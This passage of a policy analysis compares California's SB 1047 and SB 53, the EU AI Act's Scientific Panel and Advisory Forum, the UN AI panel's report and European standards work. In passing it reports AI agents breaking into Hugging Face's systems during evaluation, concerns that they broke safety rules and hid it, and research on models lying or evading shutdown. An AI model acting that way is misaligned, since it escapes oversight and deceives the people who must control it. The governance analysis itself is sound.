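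The group's practical conclusion does not depend on these comparisons, however. It recommended rules that produce evidence, such as disclosure and incident reporting. These would give early warning if catastrophe is likely and impose a fairly small burden if it is not. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 20% and someone who puts it at 0.1% can both support them. They would probably still disagree about a ban on releasing a dangerous model, which the group did not recommend.

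### SB 1047, the report and SB 53 compared

SB 53 reached its final form in September 2025. It covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The bill defines "catastrophic risk" as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. To qualify, the incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

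| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | Working group's report | SB 53 (law) | Main source of SB 53's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Assess before release; no release if the risk is unreasonable | Disclose tests and their results | Publish summaries of own risk assessments; no set standard | Company practice |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No recommendation | No duty | Bargaining |
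| Liability | Penalties tied to training cost if the model does harm | No proposal | No new liability for harm; up to $1 million per breach of the law | Bargaining |
| Published frameworks | Safety protocol, with a redacted public copy | Disclose safety and security practices | Publish a framework, follow it and review it yearly | Company practice and the report |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Mandatory for developers, voluntary for users | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; the public may report too | The report |
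| Whistleblowers | Protects employees | Consider covering dangers that break no law, and contractors | Protects employees who work on safety risks, but not contractors | SB 1047 and the report, then bargaining |
| Audits | Yearly outside audit | Independent risk assessment | None; disclose any use of outside evaluators | Bargaining |

SB 53 does little to answer Newsom's main objection to SB 1047. Like SB 1047, it selects models by the computing used to train them. Its revenue threshold also excludes small companies from most duties, although small developers were part of his worry. Industry groups pointed this out to the legislature, quoting the working group's warning that thresholds based on a developer's size could miss important players, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek. Newsom signed the bill anyway, which suggests that he had been bothered more by how heavy SB 1047's duties were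 than by which models it covered.

The law does not address bias or deepfakes either. Li had found this omission the most alarming thing about SB 1047, but she endorsed SB 53. The three co-leads said jointly in the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) that the law "moves us towards" the principles in their report.

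### What came from the report, the companies and the bargaining

The report's influence is clearest in incident reporting. The group had proposed mandatory reports from developers alongside voluntary ones from users, and legislators adopted much the same design. They also followed the group's advice to look at risks from models that companies use only internally, and to protect staff who report serious dangers even when no law has been broken. But the report did not create SB 53, which already existed in March 2025. Two of the bill's elements, whistleblower protection and a public computing cluster for researchers, had been in SB 1047.

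The published frameworks owe at least as much to the companies. Anthropic supported SB 53 and told the legislature that the bill's requirements would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many of its competitors already followed. A company can meet the transparency report requirement with its usual system card, the document that developers release with a new model. Senator Scott Wiener's office said in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision* that SB 53 turned voluntary commitments into law, as it had said of SB 1047 a year earlier. But SB 1047 would have let the state judge whether a company's precautions were reasonable, while SB 53 mostly requires a company to follow the commitments it sets for itself.

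The bargaining is easy to date because the Assembly committee analysed the bill twice. In July 2025, a month after the report, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) set out amendments that made the bill stricter. Wiener agreed to yearly outside audits from 2030 and to a duty to disclose whether a company could shut its model down. He also accepted a revenue threshold of $100 million, a figure that Anthropic had recently proposed. By September most of this had gone. In its later analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that legislators had narrowed the bill to meet its opponents' concerns. They had:

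- removed the audits, and no longer protected contractors who report dangers;
- raised the revenue threshold to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- made companies' assessments of their internal models confidential;
- limited reportable thefts of a model to those that lead to death or injury.

(One change went the other way, since the July bill had defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or serious injuries.)

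The audits were the working group's biggest loss, though they were not quite what it had asked for. It wanted outsiders to assess how dangerous the models are, while the audits proposed in July would only have checked whether a company followed its own protocol, even if that protocol was inadequate. They would still have given outsiders a legal right to look inside the company. The idea was not unusual, since bills in New York and Illinois that the group cited also included yearly audits.

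The experts' views about catastrophic risk can't be blamed for any of these concessions. The group had argued for independent checks, which legislators dropped three months later under pressure from industry.

### The law's record since January 2026

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, but the state has not yet had to publish any figures on how it works. Companies send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, along with summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Whistleblowers can report to the Attorney General. All of these reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state's first anonymised summaries are due on 1 January 2027, when the Department of Technology must also advise whether to change the definitions of the models and companies covered. Until then, outsiders can judge the law mainly by the frameworks and transparency reports that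 companies publish.

A low number of incidents in the summaries could mean that the models are safe, that companies report too little or that the definition is too narrow. The count will exclude the theft of a model if the thief has not yet hurt anyone with it. Bommasani and colleagues warned that even mandatory reporting systems can have poor compliance, and cited research on reactions to vaccines.

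Counting violations is also a flawed measure, because the count depends partly on how much each company promises. A large company breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework, but it may rewrite the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

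## The EU Scientific Panel, whose membership and powers are fixed by law

On 1 June 2026 the European Commission appointed 60 experts to the AI Act Scientific Panel, which advises the AI Office on general-purpose AI models. Newsom could choose anyone he liked for California's group, but EU law limited the Commission's choice by nationality and by ties to AI companies. The panel cannot write rules, but a majority of its members can send the AI Office a formal warning about a model, and the Office then has two weeks to deal with it. At least 14 of the 60 had worked mainly on catastrophic risk or the safety of frontier models. The Commission had advertised for that expertise, so it is hard to tell whether these experts' public views also influenced their selection.

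### What the law settles in advance

Article 68 of the Act, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68* reprints, requires members to have scientific or technical expertise in AI and to be independent of every company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models. They may not take instructions from anyone, and each must make a public declaration of interests. The article leaves the details to an implementing act, a more specific law that the Commission adopts after a committee of member states has examined it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) contains the main limits:

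- The panel has at most 60 members, who serve renewable terms of two years.
- Each EU country has between one and three nationals on the panel, if suitable people apply and the panel still covers the expertise it needs. The same goes for Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which belong to the EU's single market.
- Nationals of all these countries hold at least four-fifths of the seats.
- If two candidates are equally qualified, the Commission prefers the one from the under-represented gender.
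- During their term, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence.

The European Commission's list of members contains 49 people from the EU and the associated countries, one more than the minimum, and 11 from elsewhere. Every EU country has at least one national on the panel, and seven countries have three. Liechtenstein has none. Members count towards their country of nationality, wherever they work. The University of Cambridge's *Centre for the Future of Intelligence AI panel members announced* reports that three members work at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a British research centre. The centre therefore has as many experts on the panel as any EU country was allowed, but they count as Irish, Italian and Spanish.

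The independence rule covers only current ties, so someone who left an AI company the week before applying could qualify. Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, for example, used to work at OpenAI. A stricter rule would exclude some people with inside knowledge of frontier models. The declaration form covers the past five years of jobs, consultancy and research funding, including money from non-profits with an interest in the field. A grant from a foundation that wants to prevent an AI catastrophe should therefore appear on the form, although it disqualifies nobody. The independence rule is less clear about a member whose employer tests unreleased models by agreement with AI companies, as the research organisations Apollo Research and METR have done.

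Neither law lists the fields of expertise in detail. The European Commission did so in its *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025), which was open from June to September that year. Candidates needed a doctorate or equivalent experience, and expertise in at least one of eight fields: model evaluation, risk assessment, technical safeguards, misuse and deployment, cyber offence, companies' own security, "emergent" risks, and the measurement of computing power.

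### How the panel issues an alert

A qualified alert is a reasoned warning to the AI Office about a particular model. The implementing regulation and the European Commission's *Article 90* set out the procedure:

1. Members can start preparing an alert at any time, without a request from the Commission. They need reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk.
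2. They collect evidence. If at least three members want a hearing with outsiders, the chair may ask the secretariat to organise one. To get documents from the company, a rapporteur (the member leading the task) needs the support of a third of the panel, and the AI Office can still refuse.
3. More than half of all members must vote for the alert, which means 31 when the panel is full.
4. The panel sends the alert through a secure interface. It must give the provider's point of contact, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons.
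5. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act, but if it asks for more information, the two weeks start only once it has received it. It can then close the alert, or it can inform the AI Board and use its own powers. These allow it to demand documents, evaluate the model and request that the provider reduce the risk or withdraw the model.

An alert can also lead the Commission to classify a model as having systemic risk, which gives its provider extra duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

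The panel can thus force a decision but cannot control the outcome. The AI Office must give reasons when it refuses to request documents for the panel, but the regulation does not require it to give reasons when it closes an alert. The panel's limited access to evidence may prove a bigger weakness. Only the rapporteur and two contributors may read what the company hands over, so most of the 31 members could be voting without having seen the documents. The Commission also appoints the rapporteur. If members began an alert that the Commission did not want, they would probably have to rely on published research and their own tests.

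An alert from the panel concerns a single model and creates no new duty by itself, whereas the chairs of the Code wrote duties for every company that signed. The panel cannot, for instance, move discrimination back onto the Code's mandatory list. The panel's routine advice may come closer to rule-making, because it helps the AI Office develop evaluation methods and decide which models carry systemic risk. If the Office adopts a test that the panel recommends, companies will have to prepare for it, even though no legislator voted on it.

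### Who the 60 members are

More than 1,000 people applied, according to the University of Hamburg (2026). Most of those appointed work at universities, and the rest in independent research, civil society or organisations linked to the public sector. ELLIS (2026), a European network of machine-learning researchers, counted ten of its own people among the appointees. The table groups 28 members by the work they are best known for and gives a past or present employer for each.

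| Main field | Members | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and testing of frontier models | Bengio (Montreal), Samwald (Medical University of Vienna), Hobbhahn and Stix (Apollo Research), Gleave (FAR.AI), Hilton (OpenAI), Mazeika (Center for AI Safety), Wijk (METR) | 8 |
| Policy on frontier or catastrophic risk | Ó hÉigeartaigh (Cambridge), Anderljung (Centre for the Governance of AI), Moës (The Future Society), Brundage (OpenAI) | 4 |
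| Biological threats | Nelson (Centre for Long-Term Resilience), Pannu (Johns Hopkins) | 2 |
| Machine learning and its evaluation | Abate (Oxford), Cygert (Gdańsk), de Rijke (Amsterdam), Del Ser (TECNALIA), Heintz (Linköping), Hernández-Orallo and Pacchiardi (Cambridge), Jin (Toronto) | 8 |
| Security of AI systems | Fritz (CISPA), Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko (ELLIS Institute Tübingen) | 3 |
| Law and ethics | Castets-Renard (Ottawa), Finck (Tübingen), Simon (Hamburg) | 3 |

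The 14 people in the first three rows make up nearly a quarter of the panel. That is a minimum, because some of the 32 members outside the table may work on the same problems, and the categories overlap. For example, research on how users get around a model's safeguards is relevant to both bioweapons and ordinary fraud.

Panel members Raja Chatila and Fredrik Heintz belonged to the 2018 expert group. Anderljung, Bengio, Castets-Renard and Samwald were chairs or vice-chairs in the drafting of the Code, and they now advise the regulator on enforcing it. They know well what the text was supposed to mean, but they may be slow to tell the AI Office that part of it was a mistake.

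The panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, used to run the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The vice-chair is Nicolas Moës. The Commission appoints both, but only after the members recommend candidates by majority vote, so Ó hÉigeartaigh's selection reflects the panel's wishes at least as much as the Commission's.

### Whether the remit selects people who worry about catastrophe

The call for applications largely explains this membership. The "emergent" risks it lists include misaligned goals, deceptive behaviour, self-replication and recursive self-improvement, and loss of control appears in two of its eight fields. Knowledge of these risks was a qualification for a seat in 2025, whereas the Commission's expert group had confined much the same subject to a footnote in 2019.

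Specialists in discrimination and fundamental rights could apply under misuse or model evaluation, but they had no field of their own. The implementing regulation provided for expertise in "fundamental rights and equality, as appropriate", which left the Commission some freedom. The Commission used the call to give more space to the risks that worry safety researchers.

None of the selection criteria concerned an applicant's opinion of AI risk. As with the Code's chairs, a search for this expertise would have brought in many worried people even if the Commission had ignored applicants' public statements, because fewer sceptics make a career of studying things like deceptive models. Sceptics can do this work too, and a panel would benefit from having a few.

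The members' nationalities give some indication of how much further the Commission went. Six of the 11 members from outside the EU and its associated countries specialise in frontier or catastrophic risk, compared with eight of the other 49. The Commission had the most freedom in filling those 11 seats, because no country had a claim to them. It may have wanted more people with these concerns, or it may equally have run out of qualified Europeans, since much of the field developed in Britain and North America. The numbers are small, and only a comparison with the rejected applicants could settle the matter.

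The Commission apparently does not take Article 68's requirement of "impartiality and objectivity" to exclude people who campaign for stricter rules. Bengio had signed the 2023 statement on extinction three years before his appointment. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that in September 2026 he told the Council that AI companies themselves admit to catastrophic risks, and called for the licensing of frontier AI. His appointment doesn't show that campaigning helps, because his scientific record would have qualified him anyway.

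### The Advisory Forum

On the same day, the Commission appointed 174 members to the AI Act's Advisory Forum from more than 700 applications. In addition, the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity and the three European standards organisations have permanent seats. The Scientific Panel's members sit in a personal capacity, but the Forum exists to bring together different interests. *The Advisory Forum* (2026), from artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that Article 67 of the Act requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial members and, on the commercial side, between small and large companies. AI companies can therefore take part directly. Catarina Santos Nunes, one of the Forum's two co-chairs, would have been barred from the Scientific Panel because she is chief operating officer of Starkdata, a Portuguese company that sells AI software.

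The Forum covers the whole Act, while the panel concentrates on general-purpose AI. The Forum writes opinions when the Commission or the AI Board asks for them but, unlike the panel, cannot issue alerts. The Commission must consult the Forum before requesting harmonised standards, and this right to be consulted may turn out to be the Forum's most useful one.

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which has a member in the Forum, thinks the balance of members is wrong. ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) counts 36 members from organisations registered as non-profits, about a fifth of the total. This does not prove a breach of Article 67, because academics may also count as non-commercial. But trade associations are often non-profits too, so public-interest campaigners could hold fewer than 36 seats. ECNL's complaint about timing is harder to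 rebut, because the Commission took nine months after the call closed to choose the members, and meanwhile the Forum could not comment on its guidelines for high-risk AI or on the amendments to the Act known as the AI Omnibus.

### First work by late 2026

The Forum first met on 19 June. It did not adopt rules of procedure or elect its co-chairs until its second meeting, on 16 November, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Laura Lázaro Cabrera represents the non-commercial members. She works for the Centre for Democracy and Technology's European office, which had criticised the Code's third draft for neglecting fundamental rights. Members discussed AI companions and AI agents as possible subjects for advice.

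The panel got a faster start because of events that summer, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, analysed the case in a brief announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). On 9 October the EU panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen about loss-of-control incidents, recursive self-improvement and whether people can still monitor what models do. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described an EU investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic and raised the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a testing environment.

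The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's formal requests for information from the two companies. The Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and security. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Office also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. A panel with fewer safety researchers would almost certainly have had to discuss these incidents too, so their presence on the agenda is weak evidence that the members' own concerns set it.

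On 23 November the panel met in person for the first time and began planning its work on evaluations; cyber risk; manipulation and "socio-technical risks"; weapons; and loss of control. Apart from evaluations, which are a method, these areas closely follow the Code's four mandatory risks. Discrimination presumably belongs under "socio-technical risks". The Commission's account of the meeting mentions no qualified alert. An alert about OpenAI or Anthropic would have had little effect then, because alerts are meant to make the AI Office decide whether to use its powers, and the Office was already using them.

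## The UN Scientific Panel and the dispute over its emphasis on catastrophic risk

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations created in 2025, assesses research for governments and drafts no rules. Its 40 members can therefore show their views only through what they emphasise, by choosing which subjects to take up, how much space to give each one and how confidently to write about it. A week after the panel published its first report, on 1 July 2026, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden complained that it put frontier AI and catastrophic risk in the foreground, which they thought mirrored the research of some of the panel's best-known members. A count of pages and findings gives them little support, but they have a better case about the report's summary and about how the panel treated disagreement among experts.

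### What resolution 79/325 asks for and leaves open

The General Assembly set up the panel by consensus on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. The resolution, summarised in the UN's FAQ on the panel, requires members to write an annual report that draws on existing research about the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. They may also publish thematic briefs on subjects of their choice, form working groups and consult outside experts. The reports should be relevant to policy but may not prescribe it, so the panel cannot recommend a particular law against a danger it describes.

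The resolution confines the panel to "the non-military domain". In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) explains that it therefore left out autonomous weapons and other military AI, as well as the malicious use of chemical and biological technology where this concerns the military. This excludes some of the most familiar catastrophes, such as a war that automated systems escalate, but leaves misuse by private groups and loss of control within the panel's scope.

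The resolution contains little detail about how the panel's 40 members should reach a conclusion. Tony Oweke, who had negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. He contrasts the panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where governments set the rules of procedure, help define the questions, review drafts and approve the summary for policymakers. An IPCC assessment takes six or seven years, but the AI panel's members had four months between their first meeting and their first report, and had to invent their procedures as they went. Developing countries had wanted a channel through which governments could guide the panel on administration and governance, but richer countries fiercely opposed it.

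Governments can weaken a climate summary before they approve it, but the approval process also makes scientists defend their emphasis to people who may disagree with it. Nobody outside the AI panel has to approve its findings, so the members' own priorities can influence them more.

The closest precedent is the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs. Thirty countries agreed to it at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. Bengio's team published an interim version in May 2024 and full editions in 2025 and 2026. That report's focus on risk was justified because risk was its assignment. The UN panel also has to cover farming, schools and jobs, so its members had to decide how much of their report to devote to risk.

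### How the UN chose 40 people from 2,600

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered an open call for panel members in the autumn of 2025. UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 of them to the General Assembly. The UN's stated criteria were outstanding expertise, a mix of disciplines, a balance of regions and sexes, and the inclusion of developing countries, with "due consideration" for governments' nominations. No country could have more than two nationals on the panel. As in the EU, no published criterion concerned a candidate's opinion of AI risk.

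The General Assembly appointed all 40 panel members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay and the United States against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*). The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She objected to the UN's involvement in AI, not to alarmist scientists. Ukraine objected only to the Russian nominee, because of his links to a state-owned bank. The British representative voted in favour but urged the members to agree on, and publish, procedures for using evidence and managing differences of opinion.

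Guterres and the assembly gave Bengio his seat on the panel, but the members chose their own co-chairs. At their first meeting, on 3 March, they elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021 and campaigns for press freedom and against disinformation.

Few members of the UN panel specialise in catastrophic risks. Apart from Bengio's, only two biographies in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* mention AI safety or alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). They belong to Qinghua Lu of CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, and Maximilian Nickel of Meta. Short biographies leave things out, but the contrast with the EU Scientific Panel is large, since at least 14 of its 60 members had worked mainly on such risks. The UN's members more often work on responsible AI, language technology,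 health or how people use computers. Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics studies children's rights online, and the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh belonged to the EU's 2018 expert group.

Four members work for American technology companies: Nickel, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce. The EU panel's independence rule would almost certainly have excluded them. Oweke doubts that the panel can stay free of industry influence with these members, although governments had agreed more readily on its independence from industry than on its independence from governments.

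### The space given to each subject

Bengio told the General Assembly on 19 June how the panel had organised its work, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). The members chose seven themes together, and each then ranked the working groups they wanted to join. Every group could read the others' drafts and attend their meetings. Volunteers from the groups formed a smaller team to make urgent editorial decisions. This team met weekly and was open to all members.

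Each of the seven themes became a section of the report's main findings chapter. The table gives the pages from the start of each section to the start of the next, and the number of key points the panel listed. The last column shows how many of those points are about losing control of AI systems or about cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

| Domain | Pages | Key points | On loss of control or attacks on infrastructure |
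|---|---|---|---|
| AI science, advances and trajectories | 4 | 15 | 0 |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| Economic implications | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Security, systems and environment | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Human rights, information and democracy | 3 | 12 | 0 |
| Culture, individual autonomy and child safety | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| Management, governance and reliability | 3 | 12 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 71 | 4 |

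A stricter reader might count two instead of four, and a looser one eight. Some points about testing and oversight are relevant to loss of control without mentioning it, and the security section has a long box on how well frontier models find software flaws. But catastrophe is not the main subject by any reasonable count. The two sections on rights, democracy, culture and children together contain 21 key points, most of which describe harms that are already happening.

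An earlier chapter presents eight broader findings and divides its space in a similar way. One finding is that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, are a "governance step change". It contains the panel's longest discussion of loss of control, which takes up less than two pages, while the findings on disinformation and human rights fill about three.

The panel also writes about present harms in more concrete terms. It reports that an estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes. It describes the death of a 14-year-old boy whose chatbot had urged him to "come home". Machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Outside the bibliography, the word "catastrophic" appears only twice, both times in general warnings, and "extinction"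 does not appear.

The executive summary has a slightly longer paragraph on catastrophic outcomes and loss of control than on present harms, although a third paragraph deals with inequality and the concentration of power. A minister who reads only the summary will therefore get a darker picture of the future than the chapters give. The publicity was darker still. On its web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, the UN describes the "central warning" as safeguards failing to keep pace with AI's capabilities. At the launch, Ressa said that the risks to societies, security and the human species were already "too high", as quoted in Global Issues' *‘The science is here’* (2026).

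### How the panel handled disagreement

The panel presents its report as a "broad consensus" and adds that no member is expected to endorse every point. Ressa told the General Assembly that when 40 scientists must agree, "you build toward the center", and that the result was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". The need for consensus had a similar effect in the EU's 2018 group. Ressa's remark suggests that some members wanted stronger warnings, but she did not say what about, or whether others wanted weaker ones.

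On economics, the panel explains clearly what experts dispute and why. It reports that forecasts of AI's contribution to growth differ by a factor of about ten because they rest on different assumptions about adoption and new kinds of work. It also contrasts American data, in which young workers in jobs exposed to AI fared worse, with Danish data that show almost no effect.

The panel gives loss of control no comparable treatment. It states that the risk of losing control of AI systems "grows significantly" as they gain more freedom to act, but cites no source for this. Elsewhere it cites research on models that lied and cheated to avoid a shutdown. Those experiments show that models can behave this way, but not how likely they are to escape human control in practice. The panel also lists questions on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including AI's effect on jobs and the danger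 that private groups will use AI to cause a pandemic, but the list omits loss of control.

Bengio's earlier report had been more open about this. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report said expert opinion on loss of control varied "greatly", as quoted in e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*. Some experts thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. The UN panel could have copied those lines. Bengio's influence probably doesn't explain why it didn't, since he had already approved a fairer summary of the dispute. Haste and the need to agree on wording are more likely reasons.

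### The Umeå researchers' argument

In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), writing from Umeå, criticise the panel mainly for not explaining how it selected and ranked its topics. Without that explanation, readers cannot tell whether a subject is prominent because the panel judged it important or because of who sits on the panel. The critics name no members, though Bengio is the obvious candidate, and they write that they do not doubt the members' integrity.

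Virginia Dignum, one of the five, had reportedly opposed the passage on long-term risks while serving in the EU's 2018 group. The article discloses that she also sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel. Her history may explain why she noticed the emphasis, but it doesn't affect whether the panel should publish its method.

The researchers make five proposals. The first three are for the panel itself and the other two for the UN and its member states:

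- publish a method for weighing evidence, choosing priorities and settling disagreements, including the treatment of minority views;
- publish meeting summaries, the evidence received and replies to expert comments;
- present competing scientific positions side by side and state how confident the panel is in each finding;
- publish each member's interests and the size and conditions of every donation, and set up a standing committee that can exclude members from work where they have a conflict;
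- pay for the panel from pooled funds and separate its scientific work from its secretariat.

Some of the information they miss was already public. They write that it is unclear whether governments filter the panel's output, as they do with the IPCC's summaries, but the UN had stated that the findings are not subject to its review or approval. Bengio had also explained how the members formed the working groups, three weeks before the article appeared. What he did not explain is why security had to share a group with the environment, or why the summary gives catastrophe as much room as present harms. (The article also misquotes the disclaimer as saying that "no member endorses every point", which would be a much stranger admission.)

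The objection to the panel's sources is sound. The panel warns that AI companies design most of the safety tests of their own models, yet it uses company evidence itself. Its box on cyber capabilities, for example, relies heavily on Anthropic's account of its Mythos model. Mozilla provides some confirmation of that account, having fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

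### Did the members or the evidence decide the emphasis?

The researchers are right that the report emphasizes frontier AI, since the panel itself names general-purpose systems as its main topic. The report gives little attention to the older type of software that screens job applicants or welfare claims, and only a few scattered sentences to discrimination as such. But the researchers are mostly wrong that inequality and present harms receive "much thinner treatment" than catastrophe, because the panel repeatedly discusses neglected languages, the concentration of computing power and the exposure of poorer countries.

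The panel's report draws on its members' own research, most clearly Bengio's. It cites the 2026 edition of his safety report seven times, under two bibliography entries, and takes from it the idea of an "evidence dilemma", in which governments must act on AI before the evidence is complete because waiting may leave them too late. The UN gives this idea a prominent place in its own summary. The idea is not explicitly about catastrophe, but it favours early action, which matters most to people who fear an irreversible disaster.

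But the same is true of members with other interests. Bernhard Schölkopf, a German specialist in machine learning, co-wrote the essay behind the report's full-page explanation of why fluent text need not be true. Anna Korhonen of Cambridge co-wrote the study that the panel cites for the number of languages AI neglects. The finding that AI erodes "the shared reality" reads like one of Ressa's speeches. Experts tend to cite what they know, so this panel produced a long report on many subjects. The panel had few safety specialists and wrote mostly about other subjects, as we would expect if a panel's composition influenced its report mainly through the number of members from each field.

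The summary is harder to explain that way. The evidence may have persuaded members who had no earlier stake in the question. By the spring of 2026 there were published experiments in which models broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and others in which models recognised that they were being tested. Or the members may have deferred to a famous co-chair on a subject they knew less well. The Umeå researchers want the panel to publish the drafts and the records of the editorial team's weekly meetings, which would help to settle which explanation is right.

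A second critique, Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel defines AI as systems that learn from "experience represented by data", leaving out the people who build them. It argues that this wording makes AI seem like an independent agent and so prepares readers for warnings about loss of control. The criticism fits the definition but not the rest of the report, where the panel writes that AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable" and that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release.

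### The brief on loss of control

The panel's first brief, on 21 September, was about loss of control, a subject that neither the panel nor the EU nor China had proposed earlier. In July the panel had listed possible subjects for its thematic briefs, including the environment, child safety and how well existing rules work. The EU had suggested its own list in June, ranging from education to cybersecurity, and China had asked the panel to treat help for developing countries as a core issue.

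The obvious reason is that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in the meantime. The EU Scientific Panel and the AI Office took up the same incident, so a UN panel with different members would probably have taken it up too. The July list had also allowed for other issues "as they arise".

The panel's composition may have had more influence on how it interpreted the incident. In its announcement, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says the default interpretation is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. It then describes a "more insidious and grave concern" that the way companies now train agents can give them aims of their own and lead them to deliberately break safety rules and cover it up. A panel of security engineers might have focused mainly on the neglected precautions. Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that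 allowed it had come together in a real system, as researchers had long warned.

The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The definition is broad enough to cover both a runaway program in one company's network and a takeover. But the panel was more careful about uncertainty here than it had been in July, separating what the incident showed from what more capable systems might do later. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the lack of a prediction as reassurance.

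### The members' funding ties

Four days after the brief came out, the British newspaper Byline Times questioned the panel's independence from the companies it had just assessed. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the two companies, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

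In June, the EU's representative had already asked the co-chairs how they managed conflicts of interest in practice, given that many members had links to technology companies or AI laboratories. The UN requires members to disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, but the July report contained no individual declarations. It named the panel's donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts they gave. Tucker and colleagues had warned that naming donors does not by itself manage their influence.

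Such ties could push a member in either direction. Someone who depends on an AI company's backers might go easy on the company. But if those backers also fund research on AI catastrophe, as some technology philanthropists do, the member might have a reason to stress the danger instead. The September brief was critical of OpenAI, which counts against the first possibility but not the second.

Tucker and colleagues point out that IPCC authors submit confidential forms to a standing committee, while the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations of interests in a searchable database. The confidential system might be enough for a panel whose reports governments review line by line. The UN panel's reports don't get that review, so the public database is the better model for it.

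## Rules written by standards committees or by the AI companies

In July 2026 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted a quality-management standard for the AI Act, more than three years after the Commission asked for one. The chairs of the Code of Practice, which serves in place of standards for general-purpose models until those exist, finished in a little over nine months. In the United States, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google plan to set safety standards through a body of their own. Companies have a much larger part in the European standards committee and the American body than in the groups led by independent researchers. A member of the European committee may work for a firm that will have to follow the standard, and the American body's founders would be writing rules for themselves.

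### How JTC 21 writes a standard

CEN and CENELEC draft the AI Act standards in Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which they created in June 2021. Both are private organisations made up of national standards bodies, which appoint the experts. A presentation on the website of the Council of the EU describes participants from more than 20 countries, among them large and small businesses, researchers, consumers and NGOs. Four organisations that receive EU money to represent small firms, consumers, workers and environmental interests also take part. Because so many national bodies appoint the experts, no single office could easily fill the committee with people who fear an AI catastrophe, or keep such people out.

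A working group writes each draft and tries to reach consensus. The draft then goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national body. After that, the national bodies hold a formal vote, so the people who wrote the text do not decide whether to adopt it. The Commission reviews the result and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Following the standard creates a presumption of legal compliance only after that citation. Member states and the European Parliament can still object afterwards.

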